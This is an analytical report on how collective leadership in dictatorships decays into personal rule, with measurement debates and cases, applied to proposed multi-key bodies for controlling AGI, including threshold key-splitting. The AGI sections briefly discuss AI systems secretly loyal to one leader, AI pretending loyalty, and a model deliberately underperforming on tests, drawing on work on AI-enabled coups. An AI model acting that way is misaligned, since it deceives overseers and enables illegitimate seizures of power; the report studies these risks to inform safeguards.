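Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. Its "presidentialism" index combines ratings of whether the executive respects the constitution, whether courts and parliament are independent of the executive, and whether other bodies can investigate the executive. *An index of personal power* instead uses V-Dem's ratings of legislative constraints, judicial constraints and corruption in the executive. Including corruption seems questionable, because the members of a committee can be corrupt and still share power.

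V-Dem's measure mostly captures whether institutions outside the executive can restrain it. The Geddes index is more relevant to collective leadership because it covers control over the party committee, appointments and armed force. A politburo that ignored every court but could still dismiss its leader should score badly on V-Dem's measure and much better on the Geddes index. Neither directly records whether the leader's colleagues could remove him.

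Blattman and colleagues compared six measures of personal rule in autocracies and found correlations from 0.12 to 0.46. The correlation between the Geddes index and V-Dem's presidentialism index was 0.23. Eight measures of whether a country was an autocracy at all had correlations of at least 0.73. The figures for personal rule appear to come from yes-or-no versions of the measures, which discard detail, so the full scores may correlate somewhat better. All six measures broadly classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as a personal dictatorship, but they give conflicting results for other important cases, including Mao's China and Iran under the Shah and the ayatollahs.

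### Hindsight, secrecy and different routes to one score

Researchers who code a dictatorship usually know how it ended, and this can affect how they interpret its early years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* uses the Geddes data and treats 1978 as Deng Xiaoping's first year in power, although Hua Guofeng was still chairman of both the party and its military commission. The date is reasonable given that Deng won, but it would have been less obvious to a Politburo member at the time.

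Secrecy can hide personal power too. Researchers can easily find out that a leader created a party, but they often have to infer whether he appointed someone for loyalty or ability. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda count 93 of 466 dictators who never made any of the eight moves. Leonid Brezhnev ruled the longest of these 93, yet he put associates into the KGB's leadership and the premiership. Perhaps these steps were too modest to count, but slow personalization happens largely through such steps.

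Two different leaders can also get the same score, because in the standard model the score depends on the sum of the a values for the signs that are present. A leader who has a private militia and has purged his officers can score the same as one who has packed the party committee and made it a rubber stamp, even though their colleagues would face quite different problems. The method also assumes that each sign means the same thing in every regime, but control of a party committee probably matters more in China than in a country where the army rules.

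In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright used dozens of features of dictatorships to separate personalism from military rule and party dominance. None of the three closely tracked the usual measures of how democratic or autocratic a country was, which suggests that the personalism index measures something other than how autocratic a country is. A harsh dictatorship can therefore have a low personalism score. The index ends in 2010, too early to include Xi Jinping's rule.

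### Early moves and failed coups

Many dictators start personalizing power in their first year. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found 166 whose first move within the party or government was to make office depend on loyalty, 83 percent of them in their first year. In the army, 139 began with loyalist promotions alone, 84 percent of them in their first year. Personalization therefore does not always build up slowly through small grabs, as Svolik's model describes, although later steps may still be gradual.

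Only seven dictators began their takeover of the army with purges alone, and they lasted 3.7 years on average. The 29 who purged as a second step lasted 16 years on average. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges work better later, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the second group includes only leaders who survived long enough to take a second step, about six years after the first.

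The best evidence on sudden rises in personal rule comes from failed coups. In data on 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, a dictator's score rose by an average of 0.009 points in years without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in years when he survived one. In a statistical model of 139 failed coups, the average score is 0.366 when the coup fails and 0.497 two years later. Most of the increase concerns the security forces, and the score still rises when researchers exclude purges from it.

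A failed coup reveals a leader's opponents and gives him an excuse to remove them. It also makes another attempt less likely to succeed, so colleagues who stayed out of the plot have more reason to accept what he does next. In Libya, for example, Muammar Gaddafi chaired a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council after the 1969 coup. He gave up the premiership in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974, and his power seemed to be declining. Some council members and army officers tried to overthrow him in 1975 and failed. He then cut the council to five members, and he abolished it in 1977.

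It is harder to show that the failed coup caused the increase, because plotters often act when a leader is already taking their power. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council on 10 December 1967, and Colonel Tahar Zbiri launched his coup four days later. Boumédiène might have taken more power even without the coup. But scores were flat or falling slightly in the three years before the average failed coup, which suggests that the coup contributed to the increase.

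Researchers also compared 23 leaders who survived coups with a weighted group drawn from 39 others who faced only successful ones. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths before the coups, but a year after the failed coup the survivors' scores were 0.06 points higher than the comparison group's. The long-run effect is weaker and statistically uncertain. A failed coup probably speeds up personalization, though some of the change may have come later anyway.

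### Civil conflict, elections and foreign money

The evidence that civil conflict triggers personalization is mixed, and so far weaker than the evidence for failed coups. The analysis of failed coups also tested civil war onsets and assassination attempts, and found no strong short-term rise in personalization after either. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the start of a civil conflict lets dictators personalize power by temporarily changing what other elites want and can do. Both results could be right if smaller conflicts have different effects from full civil wars, or if the effect takes longer to appear.

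In *Ballots for the Boss*, Puertas finds that autocracies that held multiparty elections between 1946 and 2010 tended to have higher personalism scores. Rulers who had come to power by winning such elections also had more personalized regimes. Puertas argues that elections make it harder for the ruler's allies to coordinate or defect, so they depend on him more. The causation could also run the other way, since a dictator who already controls his allies has less to fear from an election.

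Oil income is also associated with higher personalism scores, probably because it lets a ruler buy support without much cooperation from anyone. Foreign aid has no overall relationship with personalism, although governments that receive more of it are more likely to create paramilitary units. Foreign direct investment is associated with slightly lower scores.

### Do scores come down again?

Researchers have mostly used the index to explain why scores rise. The averages they report don't show how many leaders' scores fell, or for how long, so there is no reliable reversal rate to quote. Any rate would also depend heavily on the measure used. Blattman and colleagues found that the six measures they used imply quite different rates of movement between personal rule, institutionalized autocracy and democracy. One of these, an older classification by Geddes and her colleagues, gives each regime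 a single label for its whole existence, so it can't show a reversal until the regime ends.

**Under the same leader**, falls in the score seem to be small and often temporary. The average score dropped from 0.385 three years before a failed coup to 0.36 one year before, which suggests that some leaders lost power. Gaddafi seemed to give up more when he withdrew from office between 1972 and 1974, but this ended with the coup attempt of 1975. Some of the eight signs are also hard to undo, since having created a party, for example, remains true of a leader even if he stops controlling it.

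**After a leader dies or loses office**, the score is more likely to fall. Scores rise quickly in an average leader's first years, so a newcomer will usually start below a predecessor who had ruled for decades. Part of this fall comes from how the index works, because a successor who inherits a party didn't create it and needs time to promote his own officers. In Sierra Leone, Momoh put loyalists into the army when Stevens handed him power in 1985, and gained personal control of the security apparatus in 1987 after discovering a plot against him. A lower score in his first year would mainly have meant that he was new.

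The Soviet Union returned to shared rule after Stalin, and China moved towards it after Mao. Across all dictatorships, however, the average score for personal rule rose more or less steadily between 1950 and 2010. Scores fell with some changes of leader throughout those years, but not enough to stop the overall rise.

**After the whole regime falls**, the outcome varies even more. In Geddes, Wright and Frantz's 2014 data on 280 autocratic regimes, about half of regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. The new rulers may share power at first, as Gaddafi's council did, or one of them may take charge immediately. In other countries, personal rule has given way to democracy. Pinochet lost a plebiscite in 1988 and left the Chilean presidency in 1990. In Benin, Mathieu Kérékou's score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 after a failed coup in 1975, but he gave up power after losing an election in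 1991. He later won the presidency back and left again when his term ended in 2006.

A low score also doesn't prove that leaders share power in a lasting way. Many of the 93 dictators who made none of the eight moves simply didn't last. Excluding Brezhnev and one other long-serving ruler, the group averaged only 2.7 years in office. A better test would be whether the leader's colleagues can still remove him after several years, and whether this remains true under his successor. The Soviet leadership passed the first part of this test in 1964. China had orderly handovers in 2002 and 2012, but by 2022 Xi's colleagues could no longer stop him from staying. So two orderly handovers don't guarantee that shared rule will survive a third leader.

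### What follows personal rule

Grundholm, in *Taking It Personal*, argues that personalization protects a dictator from his own elite but leaves him more exposed to mass uprisings. This usually benefits him, because uprisings are rarer than plots, but it can hurt him when an economic crisis or a wave of protests in neighbouring countries brings people onto the streets. Grundholm thinks this helps explain why several highly personalized regimes fell in the Colour Revolutions in the former communist countries and in the Arab Spring. Gaddafi, for example, survived several attempted coups but fell to an uprising in 2011.

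A personal ruler's fall is less likely to lead to democracy than the end of other kinds of dictatorship, according to earlier work by Geddes and her colleagues. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also cite research linking personal rule to a greater risk of state failure when the regime collapses. This makes sense if the ruler has spent years weakening any party or army command that could have managed a transition. But he may have managed this because they were never strong, so personal rule may not be the whole cause.

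Studies also link personal rule to more violent repression, international conflict and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. An unconstrained ruler suffers less of the harm from a war and may keep more of the gains. His subordinates may be afraid to tell him that an invasion will go badly. Blattman and colleagues cite a 2012 study by the political scientist Jessica Weeks as evidence that such rulers start more conflicts. Not all of them do, and rulers in dangerous regions may both fight more and have better excuses to concentrate power.

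The estimated effect of personal rule on the economy depends on how personal rule is measured. In Blattman and colleagues' data on 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, economies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personal ones. After controlling for lasting differences between countries, worldwide shocks and earlier income, they found a clear reduction in income per person under personal rule in three of seven comparisons, of about 1 percent in the first year relative to democracy. Two of the three used a measure of how many offices the ruler holds and how free he is from party and army constraints. The third counted the branches of government that could block a policy. The Geddes index showed no such reduction.

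### Studying personalization in every kind of regime

Personalization often begins before a country becomes a dictatorship. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) introduced a separate yearly index of personalism for democracies from 1991 to 2020. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies*, by Frantz and co-authors, reports that personalism in democracies has risen and is associated with more populism, more polarization and a higher chance of democratic erosion. It treats a leader who has created his own party as a warning sign. These associations are correlations, and voters in a democracy already in trouble may be more willing to elect such a leader.

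A country that slides from democracy into autocracy leaves one of these indexes and should enter the other, just when a continuous record would be most useful. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should instead study personalization as a gradual process in all regimes, because fixed labels such as "personalist autocracy" hide important changes in how leaders use power. They say the process weakens checks and balances and collective decision-making through distinct mechanisms, and they want more attention to how it affects policy and accountability.

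Richter and colleagues suggest measuring personal rule by recording observable steps that a chief executive takes to gain power at others' expense. He can increase his own authority or reduce other people's oversight of him, either when the government makes policy or when it carries policy out. Researchers could then use the same measure to track someone like Gabriel Terra, Uruguay's elected president, before and after he closed parliament in 1933.

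Similar steps toward personal rule can have very different effects in different regimes. In 1966, for example, Uruguay's voters gave one person more power, but parliament and the next election still limited him. A measure for all regimes would therefore also have to record who can still reverse each step, which is harder to observe than the step itself.

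## Which of these mechanisms could hollow out a body that controls AGI

Nobody has yet put AGI under a multi-key body, so the historical cases can only be compared with proposals for one. The old methods that carry over most directly are filling the posts below the group with loyalists and controlling what its members know. Removing members looks harder when they are countries, but not when they are experts a president appoints.

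### Seats and votes in the proposals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving nine founding countries joint control of the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. The paper calls its specifics almost certainly wrong and offers them to give critics something concrete to work on.

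| Shareholder | Share of the project | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |
| All countries that keep to the project's rules | 10% | Unclear |

Every country with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on a board of governors. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what basic instructions the AI must follow.

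Without the founder count, the United States might be able to make major decisions alone. If all the shares counted as votes, it would need almost 15 percentage points from other countries to reach two-thirds. But if the total excluded shares that companies own or that nobody has bought yet, the United States would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 percent, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founder count. This may be an oversight, but the draft also lets two-thirds of the votes amend the treaty.

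Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* concerns a project that the US government would run alone. It models the board's appointment process on those of two nuclear regulators. One of them, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. The president nominates members with help from the National Academy of Sciences' list of qualified people, and the Senate confirms them.

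The AGI board would have to approve each major step by a supermajority, such as training a new model or starting to use one internally. It would have no say in how the government used an approved model for strategic purposes. The board could therefore stop a president from building a dangerous system but not from using a technically safe one against political rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the risk of concentrated power but leaves it outside the proposal's scope.

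### What the White House and the companies have agreed

No government appears to have adopted either plan. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and names no auditors.

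On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). Officials and the companies have since agreed that the companies will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

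The accord leaves control of the most advanced AI with the companies. Each company designates its own committee, and nobody outside the company gains the power to refuse a training run. A board committee could become a multi-key body if its members could block management's decisions, but under the accord, they only oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

### Removing members and choosing their replacements

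Octavian removed Lepidus from the triumvirate by winning over his soldiers. The equivalent in an international project would be expelling a founding country or taking away its vote. The comparison is fairly weak, because the country would keep its government, army and taxes. The chip-making countries could also retaliate by refusing to supply equipment. Forethought suggests using this threat to persuade the United States to join. But the threat would probably become much weaker once the project had enough chips, or had AI that could help design substitutes.

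A board of experts looks much more like the historical cases, because its members have no power of their own. The Senate can block a bad appointment by refusing to confirm it, but it can't necessarily stop a president from dismissing a member. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the proposal's other model, years before his term was due to end.

A leader can also take over the bodies that fill the seats, as Milošević did when his allies gained control of provincial assemblies in Yugoslavia. He needed only three seats besides Serbia's, and two belonged to Serbia's own provinces. In the international project, each founder's government would choose its own representative, so an ambitious member would need influence over several foreign governments. Four founders could block a major decision if the treaty kept the founder count. So the two cases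 are moderately similar at best, although a large country can put a lot of pressure on a small ally.

A president whose party controlled the Senate could wait for seats on the expert board to fall vacant and fill them with sympathetic people. The limit on members from one party would not help much if nominees from the other party were also loyal to the president. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that experts agree much less about who is qualified to judge AI risk than about who is qualified in nuclear safety. A president could therefore defend almost any nominee with a technical background.

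### Loyal subordinates, human or artificial

Stalin and Khrushchev gained much of their power through appointments below the Politburo. In an AGI project, the important posts would include the heads of research and security and whoever controls access to the models. The plan for nine countries lists the choice of company as a major decision, but not appointments to these posts, so the United States could presumably fill them by simple majority. The Soviet parallel is close, at least while people still do most of the work.

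The larger difference is that AI might eventually do the subordinates' work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey, as Ceauşescu's army did in 1989. If AI systems replaced most of these people and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need their cooperation. Other AI systems might appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Both dangers would arise only if AI became much more capable than it was in 2025 and governments or armies used it.

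AI subordinates could also spare a leader the problem Xi seems to have had with his generals, who could use promotions to build their own followings. AI systems that took instructions directly from the leader would have no patrons in between. But the leader might misjudge their loyalty. Forethought notes that a coup leader could later lose power to AI that had only pretended to be on his side.

AI need not make one-person rule easier. Designers could train it to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers do, and the same report predicts that they will face a lot of pressure to do so for AI used in government and the military. The hard part is specifying what AI should do when the law is unclear or when two authorities both claim to be acting legally. Whoever could change its instructions would have something like the power to replace every official at once. The plan for nine countries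 sensibly makes those instructions a major decision, and suggests that they prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

### Control of force

Gabriel Terra's control of the army and police let him abolish Uruguay's council in 1933. In an international AGI project, the host government would be in a very similar position. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, whose police or soldiers could take over the data centres there whatever the board of governors decided. The plan treats this as a real danger and would give all nine founders access to switches that shut the data centres down.

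Automated armed forces would pose a less familiar problem. Human officers have cared about votes and titles partly because these suggested whom others would obey, but automated forces might not depend on such guesses. A formal vote could restrain a leader more than it ever has if designers made the forces check for a valid joint order before acting, but a vote against him would make no difference if they made the forces obey the head of state in every case.

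Both proposals would also concentrate AGI development in one project, which could weaken outsiders who might protect one member from another. The Roman triumvirs' proscriptions similarly weakened the senate. Forethought's two papers differ somewhat on whether the risk is worth taking. The plan for nine countries favours a temporary monopoly because it would give the project time to slow down. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

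### Staying in office

Xi Jinping had China's legislature abolish the presidency's term limit in 2018, and the Roman triumvirs stayed on after their five-year term ran out. The plan for nine countries also sets a time limit. Its founding arrangements would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A country with 52 percent of the shares might be in no hurry to renegotiate, so the parallel with these rulers is fairly strong for countries.

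It is weaker for the people who would represent them. Unlike a Soviet general secretary, a US president has to leave after two terms, and the next one might give up some of the power his predecessor gained. This protection would help less if AI advanced so fast that one government could gain a permanent advantage within a single term.

OpenAI's founders argued early on about whether one person should control the company. Chief executive Sam Altman testified in May 2026 that his co-founder Elon Musk had wanted total control of a planned for-profit company and had promised to reduce it over time. Altman did not expect Musk to keep the promise because, in his experience, founders of successful companies rarely give up power. When the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk reportedly said he might pass control to his children (Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost'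 when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Musk was suing Altman at the time of the testimony, which gave Altman a motive to describe him this way.

### Control of information

Stalin moved the Politburo's real discussions into his office. The leader of an AGI project could keep a board uninformed without moving any meetings, because the board would learn what the models could do mainly from the people who built them. Of the mechanisms in this report, this one seems to have the closest parallel in an AGI project, and the problem could be worse for a board than it was for the Politburo. Stalin's colleagues could recognise a bad harvest, but board members may not be able to tell how capable a model is even after seeing its test results.

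Forethought warns that a few people at the top of a project could have access to much stronger AI than anyone else knew about. A secretly loyal model could even do badly on tests on purpose. Colleagues would then find it even harder to notice the leader taking power, and to resist it once they did. The leader could gain this advantage without dismissing or appointing anyone.

### Reasons the comparison may be too gloomy

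Joint control of AGI could use cryptography, which no historical committee had. The plan for nine countries would split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that nobody could use them to run the model unless six agreed. Octavian could win over Lepidus's soldiers, but a member who refused to help decrypt the weights would not need an army or allies to enforce that refusal. A leader could still replace or threaten the people who hold the keys. Once a model is decrypted, someone may also be able to copy it, and cryptography would not stop whoever controls the computers from training another.

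AI could also help the members watch their leader. Each member could use it to check appointments, spending and computer logs, and it might detect a pattern of small power grabs long before a busy politician would. Co-rulers often fail to act because the evidence comes too late, so earlier detection could be a real improvement. But the members would need AI about as capable as the leader's that did not secretly work for him, and they would still need some way to stop him.

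*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even powerful leaders should want strong protections now, because none knows who would end up in control. The plan for nine countries similarly argues that members of a coalition will demand checks because they fear one another. This is plausible, but fear doesn't always lead people to build good institutions. The triumvirs of 43 BC didn't know which of them would win either, and each made sure to keep his own army.

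### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI provides a partial test, because its board tried and failed to remove a powerful chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman has said that he and his co-founders set up the company partly because they thought no one person should control AGI. A nonprofit board had legal control and could dismiss him, although he was one of its six members. On 17 November 2023, four of the other five members voted him out, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

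Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Within five days the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

One reading is that Altman had already hollowed out the board's authority. Much of the evidence comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that former directors criticised Altman's candour and said he resisted their oversight. Shivon Zilis, a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had consulted it about the release.

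Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that he put it into a 52-page document, which included claims that Altman had set executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors. By the time they acted, Altman had supporters the company could not do without. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft helped drive the push to bring him back, and that Musk alleged in his lawsuit that the checks on the company had "collapse[d] overnight".

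On the other reading, the directors had a legitimate power and used it badly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that they never properly explained Altman's dismissal to him, and called the episode "amateur city". He feared that staff would leave en masse, but denied demanding Altman's return. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors, remembered Nadella wanting to put things back as they had been (The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*).

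Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said that Altman had sometimes deceived her. She still wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification because she thought OpenAI might fall apart (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Sutskever himself voted to bring Altman back because he didn't want the company destroyed. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) cites experts who blamed poor governance more than bad legal advice.

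The witnesses were hardly neutral. Microsoft was a defendant, Zilis has four children with Musk, and Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026. But the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right in 2023.

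Both readings are partly right. The directors seem to have had serious reasons for dismissing Altman, but they had not prepared the employees or Microsoft for it. Khrushchev's opponents made a similar mistake in 1957, when they won over the Presidium but neglected the Central Committee. The board also had no mild way to punish Altman once it had lost confidence in him, and the only strong one, dismissal, put the whole company at risk. The comparison with one-person rule is limited, though, because Altman was the board's employee as well as a member, a new board took over when he returned, and he did not get his own seat back until March 2024.

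The employees' threat to leave was effective because OpenAI could not replace them. Such a threat would be less effective at a company where AI did most of the research. Directors who controlled the AI systems could dismiss a chief executive without losing the workforce. But if the chief executive controlled the systems, he could ignore both the directors and the staff.

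## Design features meant to keep such a body shared

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. People who design a body to control AGI can try to make its members harder to replace or bypass. Some design features are old rules about appointments and terms of office, while others, such as splitting a cryptographic key, depend on computers. Most cause delay, and some would fail against a government that controls the buildings that house the computers.

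### Who appoints the members, and for how long

If different authorities choose different members, a leader has to win over several authorities before he can fill the body with loyalists. Under the nine-country plan, each government picks its own representative. A US board could not easily copy this, because the president nominates senior federal officials and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let department heads or courts appoint only "inferior officers", who work under a superior, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of a board that could stop the president's own AGI project would probably not count as inferior officers.

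Separate appointment also needs legal protection. For more than thirty years, local groups nominated their own representatives to the board that advises on cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the Department of Energy unilaterally ended this practice. White House officials were to pick 20 members from 25 applicants, none of whom would represent a particular group. The department said it wanted to give people near the site more influence, while a local watchdog group called the change a power grab. Because the board only gives advice, much less was at stake than with AGI.

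Staggered terms slow a takeover. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). If one term ends every two years and nobody leaves early, a president needs eight years to appoint a majority. In Yugoslavia's collective presidency, by contrast, all members' terms ended in May 1989, so Milošević's allies could fill several seats within months.

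Staggered terms do little against a leader who can stay in office longer than a full cycle of terms. They also aren't essential everywhere, since all seven Swiss councillors come up for re-election together. Long terms are a particular problem in AI, because expertise goes out of date quickly. Someone who began a 14-year term in 2012 would have taken office before any modern language model existed.

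### Trump v. Slaughter and protection from dismissal

Fixed terms give members little protection if a leader can dismiss them early. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

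On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the president's power to remove some officials. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him.

The opinion also revisits the founders' argument about plural executives. In 1787 Edmund Randolph called a single executive "the foetus of monarchy", and James Wilson answered that it was the best safeguard against monarchy. Most states then had governors who needed a council's consent to act, and many founders thought these governors were too weak. Alexander Hamilton added that when several people share an office, it is hard to tell whom to blame. These objections have force against any multi-key body, but they depend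 on voters, courts and a legislature being able to restrain the single leader, which might not be true of whoever controlled AGI.

The same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve by five votes to four, based on the independence of the country's first national banks. Trump had tried to remove one of the Federal Reserve's governors, Lisa Cook, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. The Court held that he had to give her notice and a chance to respond, and it let her keep her seat while the case continued. Slaughter had to stay out of office while the Court considered her case. This difference matters because a member who wins back a seat after a year may return too late for the decision that counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the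 only exception so far.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which describes a board that could refuse a training run, predates these rulings. That power would make the board useful, but it would probably also let the president dismiss the board's members. The board would supervise a government project, whereas the FTC regulates private companies, but this seems a weak reason to protect the members. They would be overruling the president inside his own branch of government, and no founding-era institution resembles an AGI project. A purely advisory board might have a better claim to protection, since the Court did not rule on agencies that exercise no executive power, but it couldn't refuse a training run.

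Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority, as the Congressional Research Service points out. How much this helps depends on how the votes are counted. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes in favour, however many seats are filled. A president who dismisses two opponents then has only three members left and can't get approval until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. If the rule instead requires four-fifths of those present, the three remaining supporters can approve a measure by themselves.

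The Senate may not look closely at the replacements. In August 2026 it approved more than 70 nominees to various posts in a single 51–47 vote, Wiessner reports in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (2026). Two were for the National Labor Relations Board, and their confirmation gave Republicans enough votes to overturn earlier decisions. The board's two recent Republican appointees had refrained from overturning them until their party had three members, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s Latest NLRB Pick Could Swing Biden-Era Precedent* (2026). Their restraint protected those decisions for only a few months.

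### What happens when seats are empty

Empty seats on a board can stop a project that needs the board's approval, but if the board can only object, the project continues without it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models for the proposed AGI board, can only object. It makes recommendations about the safety of US nuclear weapons plants, which the energy secretary must answer in writing but need not accept. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the board had not had all five members since 2017. It lacked its quorum of three from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025. After a year without a quorum, it can no longer hold hearings or issue formal recommendations. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the board had one member by late October 2025.

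This did not require dismissing anyone. The two members serving in August 2025 told GAO that their nominations and confirmations had each taken more than a year. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so the newest member had only about three years left when she was sworn in.

One way to avoid vacancies is to let members stay until their successors arrive. Congress restricted this in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, partly to remove members who could not work together, and now allows it only when it preserves a quorum. Letting members stay also gives a president a reason not to replace a friendly one. It would probably be better to choose in advance a deputy for each seat who would take over automatically. For a US board, the Senate would presumably have to confirm the deputies too, but it could do this before a crisis.

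### Splitting a key among several people

A leader might ignore a threshold rule written in a treaty. Cryptographers can also build the rule into a key that nobody can use until enough holders contribute their parts. The usual method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The designer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the 7. One point alone is no help, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

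If k people must cooperate, the designer uses a curve instead:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any k points determine the curve, but with only k − 1 points, every possible value of s remains equally likely, as long as the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number. A file of model weights is enormous, so a project would normally encrypt it with a short key and split only the key.

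Similar threshold controls are already in use. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, needs at least three of seven credential holders present to use the master key that protects the system's directory.

### How much protection a threshold gives

Suppose nine people hold keys, any six can act, and each has a 20 percent chance of coming under one ambitious person's control. If these chances are independent, the probability that he controls at least six is

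P = Σ C(9, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁹⁻ʲ, for j from 6 to 9,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of nine. This comes to about 0.3 percent.

The result changes if one person appoints all nine members. If there is a 20 percent chance that the appointer wants to take over, and all nine would obey, the probability of a takeover approaches 20 percent. If three independent authorities appoint three members each, a leader needs to control two of the three, and the probability is about 10 percent. Adding independent appointers therefore helps much more than adding keys.

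A higher threshold makes it harder for one person to act but easier for that person to block everyone else. If an action requires k of n keys, any n − k + 1 holders can block it. The table uses the same 20 percent chance and assumes independence.

| Keys required, of nine | Chance one person can act alone | Holders needed to block | Chance he can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 9% |
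| 7 | 0.03% | 3 | 26% |
| 9 | Less than 0.0001% | 1 | 87% |

The 20 percent figure is invented, and real chances would not be fully independent. The same crisis could frighten several holders at once, or they could all rely on the same AI adviser. The table's figures also hold only if everyone the leader doesn't control refuses him. A doubtful holder might instead consent and rely on others to refuse.

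### Split weights and kill switches

Forethought's plan would split the encrypted weights among its nine founders, though only "if technically feasible", and six of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity but only one of the nine parts. It could not decrypt a model alone, and six other founders could in principle decrypt one without it. This protects the smaller countries well, but the United States, which the rest of the plan tries to attract, may be reluctant to accept it.

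The founders would consent when they decrypted the model, but the leader might misuse it months later. One solution would be chips that stopped running the model unless enough founders kept renewing their approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends research into controls built into chips, though mainly for verifying agreements between countries.

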